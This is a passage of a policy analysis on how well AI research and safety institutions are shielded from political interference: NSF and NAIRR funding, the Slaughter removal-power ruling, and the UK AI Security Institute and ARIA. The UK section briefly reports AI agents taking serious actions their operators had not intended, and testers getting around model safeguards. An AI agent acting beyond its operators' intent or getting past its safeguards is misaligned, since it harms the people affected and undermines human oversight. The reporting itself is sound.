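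The New York Times later put the figure at $1.4 billion for the whole year, about one-fifth of the main research budget (Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026)). That sum probably overlaps with the directorates' losses, so adding the two would overstate the damage. If NSF eventually spends the money on X-Labs, the agency's total will look intact even though university researchers have lost a large part of what Congress meant for them.

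NSF also had fewer people to review proposals and sign awards, and money from Congress does little for researchers until that work is done. The agency lost about a third of its employees in 2025, and its director resigned that April. In 2026 the president dismissed its governing board, and the agency abolished its 37 divisions. AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026) reported in late November that the acting head would leave at the end of the year and that the nomination for director had stalled in the Senate.

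In its draft for 2027, the Senate committee objects to the breach of the 5% floor, rejects the administration's plan to eliminate the social science directorate, and requires NSF to release funding opportunities on time. The House version has few such protections. In November, researchers sued to stop the closure of the social science directorate, which funds 64% of American research in its fields (Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*). They may have turned to a court because a directive from Congress had failed to protect the directorate's budget.

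### The grant rule that Congress has put on hold

The 2025 terminations led to more than a year of litigation, and a proposed regulation would make future terminations easier to defend. On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and about 40 grantmaking agencies published the proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). It would rewrite the government-wide rules for grants and cooperative agreements, the type of award that pays for the NAIRR Operations Center. The proposal carries out an August 2025 presidential order that told OMB to ensure agencies can end discretionary grants "for convenience", according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

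That phrase comes from government purchasing. An agency can normally cancel an order for goods or services it no longer wants, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Potomac Law says the proposal would create a similar right to cancel grants, and argues that a binding regulation would give agencies much more power over recipients than guidance does.

Agencies could also end or suspend an award in the "national interest", judged at the time of termination, and recipients would have little procedural protection (Greenberg Traurig). A team that complied with every term of its award could therefore still lose it if officials changed their view of the national interest. According to Akin Gump, an agency could suspend any award for up to 90 days if it decided that doing so was in its own best interest. A suspension that long could do lasting harm to a small laboratory, since staff may leave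 when their pay stops.

NSF already has some of this power. *Chapter XII* of its guide to awards allows it to end an award that no longer serves the programme's goals, "to the greatest extent authorized by law". A recipient can dispute such a decision, because the programme's goals are usually written down and a court can compare them with the agency's reasons. A judge would find it much harder to review an official's view of the national interest.

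OMB wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but the continuing resolution blocks it for now. The block expires with the resolution on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Stand Up for Science Foundation points out that the Senate's draft bills neither repeal nor pause the rule, and would only preserve the rates at which agencies reimburse universities for overheads.

In July, NSF released a draft of its award guide. Many of the changes bring the agency into line with OMB's proposal before the outcome of that proposal is known (Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). Researchers may therefore face parts of the government-wide rule in NSF's own conditions even if Congress keeps blocking it.

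### Why NAIRR grew while its host shrank

The most obvious explanation is that the president's advisers wanted NAIRR. It appears by name in the AI Action Plan, and the centre's deputy director says its work aligns with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The administration also favoured AI in its budget requests. For 2026 it proposed $655 million for AI at NSF, 3% more than in 2024, even as it sought to shrink the agency. AI's share of the agency's discretionary budget would have grown from about 7% to about 17%.

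The request favored AI as a theme, but it would have cut NSF's computing directorate, which has the most expertise in AI, by 65%. Working on AI did not protect individual researchers either, as the cancelled deepfake grants show. NAIRR had the advantage of being a named presidential project meant to help industry and science in general.

The Operations Center also costs only $7 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of NSF's budget, because companies and other federal programmes provide much of what it distributes. Closing it would save almost nothing, and officials would have to explain the decision to some of the country's largest technology companies. Teams in every state benefit from it, which probably helps it keep support in Congress.

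It's hard to say which of these advantages mattered most, since NAIRR had all of them at once. But none of them protects it from a change of government or budget cuts. A new president could have other priorities, and partners who donate computing can stop. NVIDIA's original pledge covered only two years. If the companies left, NAIRR would have to pay for replacements from the NSF budget, which the White House has twice tried to halve.

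Political favour can also affect what a broker does. NSF's programme office oversees the Operations Center, which must work to goals set by NSF and other federal agencies. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that public computing schemes need to safeguard researchers' independence from government as well as from companies. The Operations Center's user forum only collects and passes on researchers' feedback, and has no power to stop NSF from favouring some kinds of project over others.

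### What a five-year agreement protects

The centre's award is a cooperative agreement, which works much like a grant except that the agency takes an active part in the project. The award runs for five years, past the end of the present administration, but the invitation to bid makes continued funding depend on "NAIRR priorities", the centre's performance and the availability of funds. Congress controls only the last of these. NSF judges the centre's performance and, together with other agencies, can redefine NAIRR's priorities.

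Awards like this usually arrive in instalments, often one a year, and NSF owes the centre only those it has already committed. If the centre keeps paying its staff while it waits for the next instalment, it does so at its own risk. Under NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2024), the agency has no obligation to cover such spending if Congress has not provided the money, or if NSF decides to award less than the recipient expected.

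Each instalment can also bring new rules. NSF's current terms apply to new cooperative agreements and to "funding amendments to existing cooperative agreements" dated on or after 31 July 2026, according to its page of award conditions. NSF had issued the previous version seven weeks earlier. If OMB's rule takes effect, NSF could therefore attach the broader termination clause to the San Diego centre's next payment. To refuse the clause, the centre would probably have to refuse the money too.

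Research grants commonly run for several years, but NSF cancelled more than 1,500 signed grants in 2025. These cancellations are the best evidence of how well a signed award protects its holder. No government has yet wanted to end the Operations Center's agreement, so its survival so far is better evidence of NAIRR's popularity than of the contract's strength.

The agreement does give the Operations Center some protection against interference short of termination, because it has a written scope of work. The commerce secretary, by contrast, could rewrite CAISI's duties in a statement. Under the 2024 terms, the NSF official in charge may request additional work only within the written scope, and may not issue instructions that amount to a change in the project. To give the centre a different mission, NSF would have to amend the agreement or wait for a scheduled review.

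The centre's staff are also safer. The director, Frank Würthwein, and the rest of the leadership work for universities, so a president cannot dismiss them and layoffs at NSF do not directly affect them. Ending the award early would take a formal decision, which the university could ask NSF to review and might challenge in court. This makes it harder to close the centre quietly, though a long lawsuit would do little to help employees whose salaries had stopped.

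A university host brings a different risk. A dispute between the administration and the University of California could affect NAIRR even if no one in the federal government objected to NAIRR itself. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, May 2026) reported that NSF might be limiting money to certain universities for unclear reasons.

The first serious test will probably come in about September 2028, when NSF reviews the centre's first 24 months. The result will affect how much support the centre receives for the remaining three years. Because the review falls just before a presidential election, the current administration's officials will set the expected funding for a period mostly under the next administration. The next administration could still revise that funding at the following instalment.

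NSF could reduce the danger by committing all $35 million at the start. The centre would then lose its income only if Congress cancelled money already promised or NSF terminated the agreement. That would protect the portal, the training and the help desk, but the supercomputers and company models would still depend on other awards and donations.

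## The dismissal of the National Science Board and the limits of fixed terms

Congress created NSF and its governing board, the National Science Board, in 1950, and designed the board to outlast any one president. The president appoints its members, usually about 25, to six-year terms that end at different times, so the board should never change completely at once. According to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026), the board advises the president and Congress, approves major awards and guides the agency's future. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* adds that by law the board approves NSF's budget and its members must be eminent in their fields.

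The board had much more formal protection than CAISI or NAIRR. But on 24 April 2026, the Presidential Personnel Office e-mailed all 22 sitting members to say that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately". The e-mail gave no reason, and the White House did not immediately answer questions about it.

Former members could only guess at the motive. Roger Beachy, a biologist, suspected that the White House wanted to make room for advisers to its nominee for NSF director. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist, thought the White House might have wanted to stop the board from lobbying Congress over the 2027 budget. The board was also about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China. In June, Representatives Ro Khanna and Haley Stevens wrote to NSF and the personnel office asking for an explanation, according to IANS's *China gains edge as Trump sacks science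 board, Democrats warn* (2026).

The dismissed members included Beachy, whom Trump himself had reappointed in 2020 for a term due to end in 2026 anyway, so the White House was not singling out a predecessor's appointees. Trump could also have gained a majority without dismissing anyone. If six-year terms expire evenly, a president who fills every vacancy chooses about two-thirds of the board in four years, so fixed terms could only delay a president's control of the board.

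### An empty board and an acting director

Only Congress can abolish the board, so it still exists in law. But its seats remained empty in September, according to Widder, and without members it can't approve a budget or an award. NSF continued its work without the board and chose the operator of the new NAIRR centre that same month.

The board had lost influence before its members were dismissed. Victor McCrary, its chair, said NSF's leaders had been told to keep the agency's spending plans from the board, and several members said this instruction came from OMB. The board could do little with its power to approve the budget if it could not see those plans.

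Fixed terms are supposed to make members willing to object to this sort of treatment. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, an engineer on the board, agreed with scientists who thought the board had protested too little. She told *Nature* that members should have spoken up "all along". McCrary replied that members had rallied support for NSF in Congress and industry.

NSF has also lacked a confirmed director since April 2025. Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, is a biotech investor who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He would be the first NSF director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer (Quinn, 2026, *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?*). The Senate never held a hearing on his nomination. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, scheduled a vote for 18 November but cancelled it and opposed O'Neill because of his record at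 the CDC. The next Senate, which Democrats will control, will probably make the decision, though AIP reported that the White House still seemed to support O'Neill.

According to a staff memo quoted in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026), NSF will be "working closely with the White House" to replace Brian Stone, the departing acting director, if the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by 1 January. NSF could therefore start 2027 with no board members, no confirmed director and an acting head whom the White House helped to choose.

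### What a fixed term protects

A fixed term sets when an appointment expires, but it doesn't necessarily prevent an earlier dismissal. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President".

Staggered terms end at different times, so a new president inherits some of the previous president's appointees. Party-balance rules limit how many seats one party can fill. For example, no more than three of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, may belong to one party. Of these devices, only for-cause removal protection restricts dismissal.

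Fixed terms, staggered appointments and party-balance rules all depend on protection from dismissal at will, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A president who can dismiss members at will can end their terms early, regardless of the staggered schedule. The president can also defeat party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party. In March 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had two Republicans and two Democrats, and Trump fired both Democrats. The commission still complied with its party-balance rule, which sets a maximum for each party but no minimum.

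The science board's statute sets the length of a member's term but not the grounds for ending it early, and it appears never to have included for-cause protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the Securities and Exchange Commission also had no formal removal protection, yet this had generally not stopped it from being independent. In 1958 the Supreme Court found implied protection for members of a commission that decided war claims. But the science board did not judge claims, so its members would have had a weaker case for such protection. They relied mainly on presidents' restraint, and a former chair called the mass dismissal unprecedented.

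### The end of Senate confirmation in 2012

Congress stopped requiring Senate confirmation for the board's members in 2012. Widder argues that this "opened a door" for the White House to fire them in 2026 and blames the research community for accepting a change it did not understand.

That probably overstates what confirmation would have done. Senate approval of a board member does not stop a president from dismissing that member later. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats dismissed from the FTC, had been confirmed unanimously in 2018. Congress also can't require the Senate's consent to a dismissal, because the Supreme Court struck down such a rule in 1926.

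Senate confirmation would have made the members harder to replace. A president who dismisses a confirmed board must persuade the Senate to accept the successors, which takes time and invites public hearings. That would hinder a president who wanted a friendly board quickly, but the White House had named no successors by September, so confirmation would have made little difference by then. Senators might have defended the members more strongly if they had confirmed them, although that is hard to test.

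### How the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*

The science board's members lost their jobs while the Court was considering whether Congress could protect such officials from removal at all. Trump had dismissed dozens of people from commissions with for-cause rules, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The law allowed the president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump accused Commissioner Slaughter of none of these and told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

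On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No one can do this alone, so Congress creates offices to help. Roberts reasoned that the people in these offices use the president's power, and that presidents can't be responsible for subordinates they can't dismiss. He also argued that voters know whom to blame if presidents control their subordinates.

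The Constitution does not mention dismissal, so Roberts relied heavily on history. In 1789 the first Congress debated who could remove the secretary of foreign affairs. The House deleted a clause giving the president this power because the clause implied that he did not already have it. Roberts took this to mean that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress can't limit it. The Court had used the same debate in *Myers v. United States* (1926) to uphold the dismissal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required.

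The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a legally valid reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court sided with the executor, reasoning that the FTC exercised no executive power because it filled in the details of laws and helped judge disputes. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection from dismissal.

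Roberts argued that the Court had since abandoned the reasoning behind that decision. In later cases it had treated writing binding rules, judging cases inside an agency and filing lawsuits for the government as executive acts. In 1988 it had acknowledged that even in 1935 the FTC's powers were at least partly executive. Only the idea that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the president's control survived, and Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

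After that, the FTC was an easy case because it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases itself and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

Slaughter also argued that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision when it built independent agencies. Roberts answered that this reliance was the problem, and that agencies shielded from the president do not escape politics but often become more obedient to Congress. His point has some merit, since the science board's members had turned to Congress to defend NSF. But a broker threatened by a president may be better off depending on Congress.

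### The dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the Constitution left the question to Congress and the president. In her reading, the first Congress decided only that a president could dismiss an official without a statute expressly permitting it, not whether a statute could limit dismissals. Roberts replied that these were the same question, because Congress can't reduce a power that the Constitution gives the president. Much of the historical dispute depends on whether the two questions are separate.

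The justices also disagreed about accountability. Sotomayor accepted that it matters, but said elected politicians should weigh it against continuity and impartial administration. She noted that presidents already had considerable influence over protected agencies, because they often choose the chair and can use OMB's budget process to steer policy. The FTC's priorities had changed with each recent administration. This influence is a good argument against calling such agencies unaccountable, but it also suggests that for-cause protection never insulated them very thoroughly.

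Her practical objection was that the majority left the limits of its rule unclear. Roberts did not fully define executive power, but wrote that an agency exercises it when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026), a critical essay in The Regulatory Review, called this as expansive a definition "as one could imagine". But the words "against private parties" could exclude an institution that deals with AI developers only by agreement.

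### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* to uphold an order keeping Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office during her lawsuit. Trump had tried to dismiss her from the US central bank in August 2025, and in her case he said he had cause. Roberts wrote that lifting the order "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia.

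Roberts justified the exception on historical grounds. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in the country's early decades, influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. The Court placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should matter only for monetary policy, and how closely a modern agency must resemble those banks to qualify for the exception.

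The decision does not guarantee Cook's job. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. Whether Trump has sufficient cause to fire her will depend partly on facts the courts have yet to settle. The ABA Journal reported that two dissenters, Justices Samuel Alito and Gorsuch, thought the Court had taken the case too early, while two others, Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought the majority was wrong on the substance.

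An AI access broker could hardly claim the same exception, because it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor and arranging access to models has little to do with controlling the money supply. But Cook's case shows how much an early court order matters. She kept her post while she sued, whereas Slaughter was out of hers for most of the 15 months between her dismissal and the decision. A board member whose term is running out may get little more from a late victory than back pay, which is all Humphrey's estate won.

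### Two imagined brokers

Suppose Congress created a broker that signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, arranges access for researchers and publishes test results, but can't order a company to do anything. A board runs the broker, and the president can dismiss its members only for neglect or misconduct.

The broker's lawyers would have a reasonable case for keeping the for-cause rule. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that some offices Congress creates may have no executive power. It distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can simply help Congress legislate. It also named organizations with congressional charters, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, that plainly do not exercise the president's power. This reasoning would best fit a broker that mainly tested models and reported to Congress.

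The government's lawyers could answer by comparing the broker to the Portland postmaster. Running a post office is mostly a service to the public, and even Slaughter agreed that the job was purely executive. Allocating publicly funded computing time looks rather similar, especially if the broker is part of a department and signs contracts for the United States. Sotomayor also listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to come under the president's control, so a broker may not be safe merely because it investigates and publishes. The for-cause rule might survive, but Congress would be unwise to make it the broker's only protection.

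If the same board could order developers to hand over models, write binding rules for access and fine companies that refused, its powers would closely resemble the FTC's, and the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The power to compel developers would stop companies from refusing access, but it would also give the president control of the people who decide when to use it.

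When the Court finds a for-cause clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes out the clause and keeps the rest of the law. A board that Congress meant to be independent could therefore keep its compulsory powers but come under the president's control.

Congress could give an ordinary department the power to compel access and let the broker choose the researchers. This would strengthen the broker's claim to for-cause protection. But if the department refused to use its power, the broker would again depend on companies' goodwill.

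*Slaughter* also left open the status of inferior officers, who work under a more senior appointee. The head of a small testing office in the Commerce Department might be one. An 1886 decision allows Congress to protect some of these officials from dismissal, and the Court did not overrule it. But in recent cases the Court had described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, so an office director who signs agreements and manages staff may not qualify. Boards whose members are not appointed by the president raise separate questions.

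### What Congress can still do

Congress can require the Senate to confirm a broker's leaders. As O'Neill's nomination shows, this can keep out someone senators consider unsuitable. However, it doesn't protect a good director from removal, and a stalled nomination may leave an acting official in charge for months. The requirement is most useful when a broker's supporters fear an unqualified appointee more than a vacancy.

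A quorum rule stops a board from acting unless enough members are present. The National Transportation Safety Board already has one, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can use such a rule to halt an agency by refusing to confirm new members. This may restrain a president who wants a regulator to act, but a president hostile to a broker may be happy for it to do nothing. Congress could prevent a shutdown by letting staff continue existing agreements and awards without a quorum, while requiring a quorum to cancel them or change the rules for access.

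Congress could also require a supermajority. On a five-member board with at most three members from one party, requiring four votes would force the president's party to win over at least one other member. The rule must count all five seats, because otherwise the president could dismiss the two members from outside the party and the remaining three could meet the threshold alone. With all five seats counted, those dismissals would leave the board unable to act, so the rule would need the same exception for work already under way.

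These procedures have a better legal footing than for-cause protection, since the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies do their work. But they are slow, and a broker may have only days to test a model before its release. A board that needs a member of each party to approve every test could easily miss the chance. It would make more sense to require the supermajority only for decisions such as ending an agreement or excluding a group of researchers.

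Finally, Congress can give the broker fewer powers. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that presidents now control agencies that can write rules, prosecute violations and judge the cases. He suggested that Congress might not have granted so much power if it had known the agencies would lose their independence. Taking that power back is difficult because a president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

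Congress can address this when it creates a new broker, either by limiting the board to voluntary agreements or by providing that any compulsory powers expire if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal. If those powers expired, the broker would lose its authority over developers, but no president could gain control of powers that Congress had meant for an independent board.

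## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, cancelled computing projects and ARIA

When the White House tried to halve NSF's budget, Congress refused. A British institution can expect less help from its legislature, because the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can use it to pass both budgets and laws. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament either.

Some British research bodies have much more legal protection than others. UK AISI is a team of civil servants without a founding statute. The public supercomputers planned in 2024 were backed only by ministers' promises. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with a high risk of failure, has its own Act of Parliament. The Act bars ministers from dissolving the agency by order before 2032.

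### Two parties and two ministries

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, announced UK AISI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came from his meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of development surprised even them.

Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American office went through a similar change four months later. Kyle still warned, in a letter to Parliament that year, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

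In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the UK government's announcement about Burnham's new AI taskforce, specifically places the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The institute had been a directorate of DSIT with no separate legal status, so Burnham could move it without passing a law.

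A move like this is disruptive even when ministers value the unit. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that redistributing DSIT's work would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quoted a consultant who had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute and got no confirmation until September, perhaps partly because of the upheaval. Testing continued, however, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

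### What a four-year budget settles

British governments set most ministries' budgets through spending reviews, in which the Treasury agrees limits for several years at a time. The review of June 2025 gave UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. ARIA was to get at least £1 billion, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures, in millions of pounds:

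| Financial year | UK AISI | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 184 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 220 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 300 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 300 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 400 |

In 2025, ministers planned to cut the budget of UK AISI, which had no statute, by 9% and then freeze it for four years while prices rose. DSIT described this as enough "to maintain current operations". The yearly budget of ARIA, which did have a statute, would more than double over the same period, and DSIT said it would look for chances to add to it.

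A year later, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (published on 24 October 2026), the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million. If that money covers the same four years as the £240 million, the institute will have an average of £90 million a year, over a third more than in 2025/26. It already had several times the budget of its American counterpart. Some of the increase will probably pay for new duties, since Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries and asked it to draft international standards.

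A settlement of this kind helps an institution plan. In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the research lobby group CaSE welcomed the longer-term security and noted that this was the first multi-year research budget since 2022. But a settlement is an agreement within the government and gives the recipient no legal right to the money. Parliament still votes on spending every year. The sums it approves are ceilings, and Britain has no equivalent of the American law against impoundment, so ministers can spend less.

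DSIT also reserved the right to move money between years and take it from underperforming programmes, and it told readers to treat its figures as "a guide". This flexibility let the Treasury give UK AISI more money in 2026, and it would let a later chancellor take that money back. Less than nine months after DSIT published the figures, it no longer existed.

### The promised statute

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says the government promised, in its response to the proposals in the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make UK AISI a statutory body. Labour's 2024 manifesto also promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The commentator oliritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026) that a Burnham government should finally introduce those rules.

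The institute apparently still had no statute in early December 2026. In its October plans, the government said it might use a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to deal with the reporting of serious AI incidents. Burnham mentioned the same bill on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, asked companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation, but he did not announce a bill for the institute.

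Calls for a statute often combine two proposals, one to protect the institute from ministers by giving it its own legal existence and duties, and another to give it power over companies. On 16 June, a member of the House of Lords asked for such power over companies. The member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, that Anthropic had released the models regardless, and that the institute should be able to delay or prevent such launches (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP raised the weakness of voluntary commitments in May, a minister replied that regulations already covered AI at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief).

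The limits of voluntary access became clearer in September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Opposition politicians raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A statute that only secured the institute's existence would not have required Anthropic to share the model.

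Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has argued that laws are not enough without expert institutions. He pointed out in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that early laws on child labour achieved little until the government created factory inspectors in 1833. This is a fair argument for hiring the institute's hundred or more technical experts before writing detailed rules. But unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter the mills, the institute's testers have no comparable right to examine a model.

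### The supercomputers shelved in 2024

In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of public computing projects for researchers that the Conservatives had announced. About £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a set of supercomputers that serves much the same purpose as NAIRR.

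Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without providing for it in its spending plans. That argument did not address whether researchers needed the machines. An announcement is weak protection because, like an American authorization, it can specify a large sum without supplying the money. Ministers could drop the projects without a vote in Parliament, but researchers kept the benefit of about £300 million that the government had already distributed for the AI Research Resource.

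Labour changed course five months after the cancellations, when its Action Plan of January 2025 set a goal of expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold. The June spending review gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the plan, and Civil Service World lists the expansion among the projects the money would fund. The review also pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to Pinsent Masons.

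The Edinburgh project therefore went ten months without a promise of funding, and the new promise was at least £50 million smaller than the old one. Researchers probably lost more than ten months, because restarting a large purchase usually means repeating some of the planning and bidding. The expansion of the AI Research Resource went five months without a new commitment and ten months without a budget.

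No law required the government to bring the projects back. Ball notes that Starmer had come to rely on AI for economic growth. The spending review gave ministers a chance to fund computing that the plan needed. A government with different economic ideas could have left both projects cancelled.

### What ARIA's Act protects

ARIA funds research and does not arrange access to models, but Parliament could give an access broker a similar founding law. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* makes ARIA a corporation separate from the Crown, with its own staff and property. ARIA may borrow, accept gifts and form companies. Abolishing DSIT did not change this legal position, because the Act gives the government's powers over ARIA to "the Secretary of State", which in British law covers any minister of that rank.

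The Act protects ARIA's executives fairly well. A minister chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints all other executives in consultation with the other non-executive board members. A minister may block an appointment or remove an executive only for reasons of national security. A chief executive can serve at most two fixed terms of up to five years each.

The chair's position is much weaker. A minister appoints the chair and nearly all the other non-executives. Non-executives must form a majority of the board. The minister can remove them for long absence or unfitness, but also on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". That last ground is so broad that the chair has little more security than a member of the American science board had. A minister who wanted to redirect ARIA could replace the chair and wait for the new one to choose different executives.

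Ministers can have good reasons for using this power. A UK Parliament committee expressed concern in a 2026 letter that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had been given a global lobbying role. The Act lets ministers make rules about board members' conflicts of interest, and if those rules failed, ministers could dismiss the member concerned. Strong for-cause removal protection would make a chair safer from political pressure, but could also make it harder to remove one with close ties to a company.

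### What the ten-year bar binds

The Act also lets a minister dissolve ARIA by regulations, a type of law that ministers write and Parliament can approve or reject but not normally amend. The minister can't use this power until 24 February 2032, ten years after the Act was passed. The minister must first consult ARIA, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. When the government introduced the bill in 2021, it said that ambitious research takes patience and that ARIA needed long-term security (Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021)).

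The bar prevents a minister from abolishing ARIA by regulations until 2032. But Parliament can repeal any earlier Act, so a government with a majority could introduce a short bill to abolish ARIA at any time. Ministers would have to defend the bill in debate, and the House of Lords could usually delay it for about a year.

The dissolution clause makes ARIA less secure in one respect. Without it, ministers would always have needed a new Act to abolish the agency. From 2032 they will be able to do so more quickly through regulations, which may also amend other Acts as a consequence. The Lords can only delay most bills but can reject regulations outright, though they rarely do.

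The bar doesn't guarantee ARIA any funding. Under the Act, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA, on conditions that can include repayment, but there is no minimum amount. Ministers set ARIA's first budget, which was £800 million over five years according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. A hostile government could stop the grants, leaving ARIA with its board and legal status but almost no money.

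Ministers also have less obvious ways to influence ARIA. They must consent to what it pays its staff, a power that would matter to a broker competing with AI companies for staff. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) makes the arrangements between ARIA and DSIT subject to other instructions from DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury "where appropriate", though the agreement creates no legal powers.

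The national security exception would cause an AI broker the most trouble. A minister may give ARIA binding directions that they consider "necessary or expedient" for national security. Most of ARIA's research has little to do with national security, so the exception leaves it considerable freedom. But UK AISI tests models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks and help make weapons. If UK AISI were governed by ARIA's Act, a minister could plausibly invoke national security to direct much of its work, veto its choice of executives or remove them.

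### Why the institute without a statute grew

UK AISI was too small to be an obvious target for savings. It received about 0.5% of the £13.9 billion research budget that DSIT announced for 2025/26. By contrast, cancelling the supercomputers removed £1.3 billion of commitments at once.

The institute also produced work that ministers wanted. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May it published tests showing that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024.

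Alarm about AI then increased over the summer, when several AI agents took serious actions that their operators had not intended. UK AISI itself had to report one of these incidents, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September in *Artificial intelligence update*. The following month the government announced the extra £120 million, although an accident during testing might have cost another institution some of its funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to growing concern about such incidents, which had put governments under pressure to act.

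The AI Security Institute's lack of legal powers may also have helped it survive. A regulator that could block products would probably have made enemies in the industry, and ministers trying to attract investment might have hesitated to expand it. A voluntary testing body places fewer demands on companies, but they can also choose to cooperate less with it.

None of these advantages depends on a statute, so a prime minister less worried about AI could cut the institute's budget, move it again or close it without passing a law.

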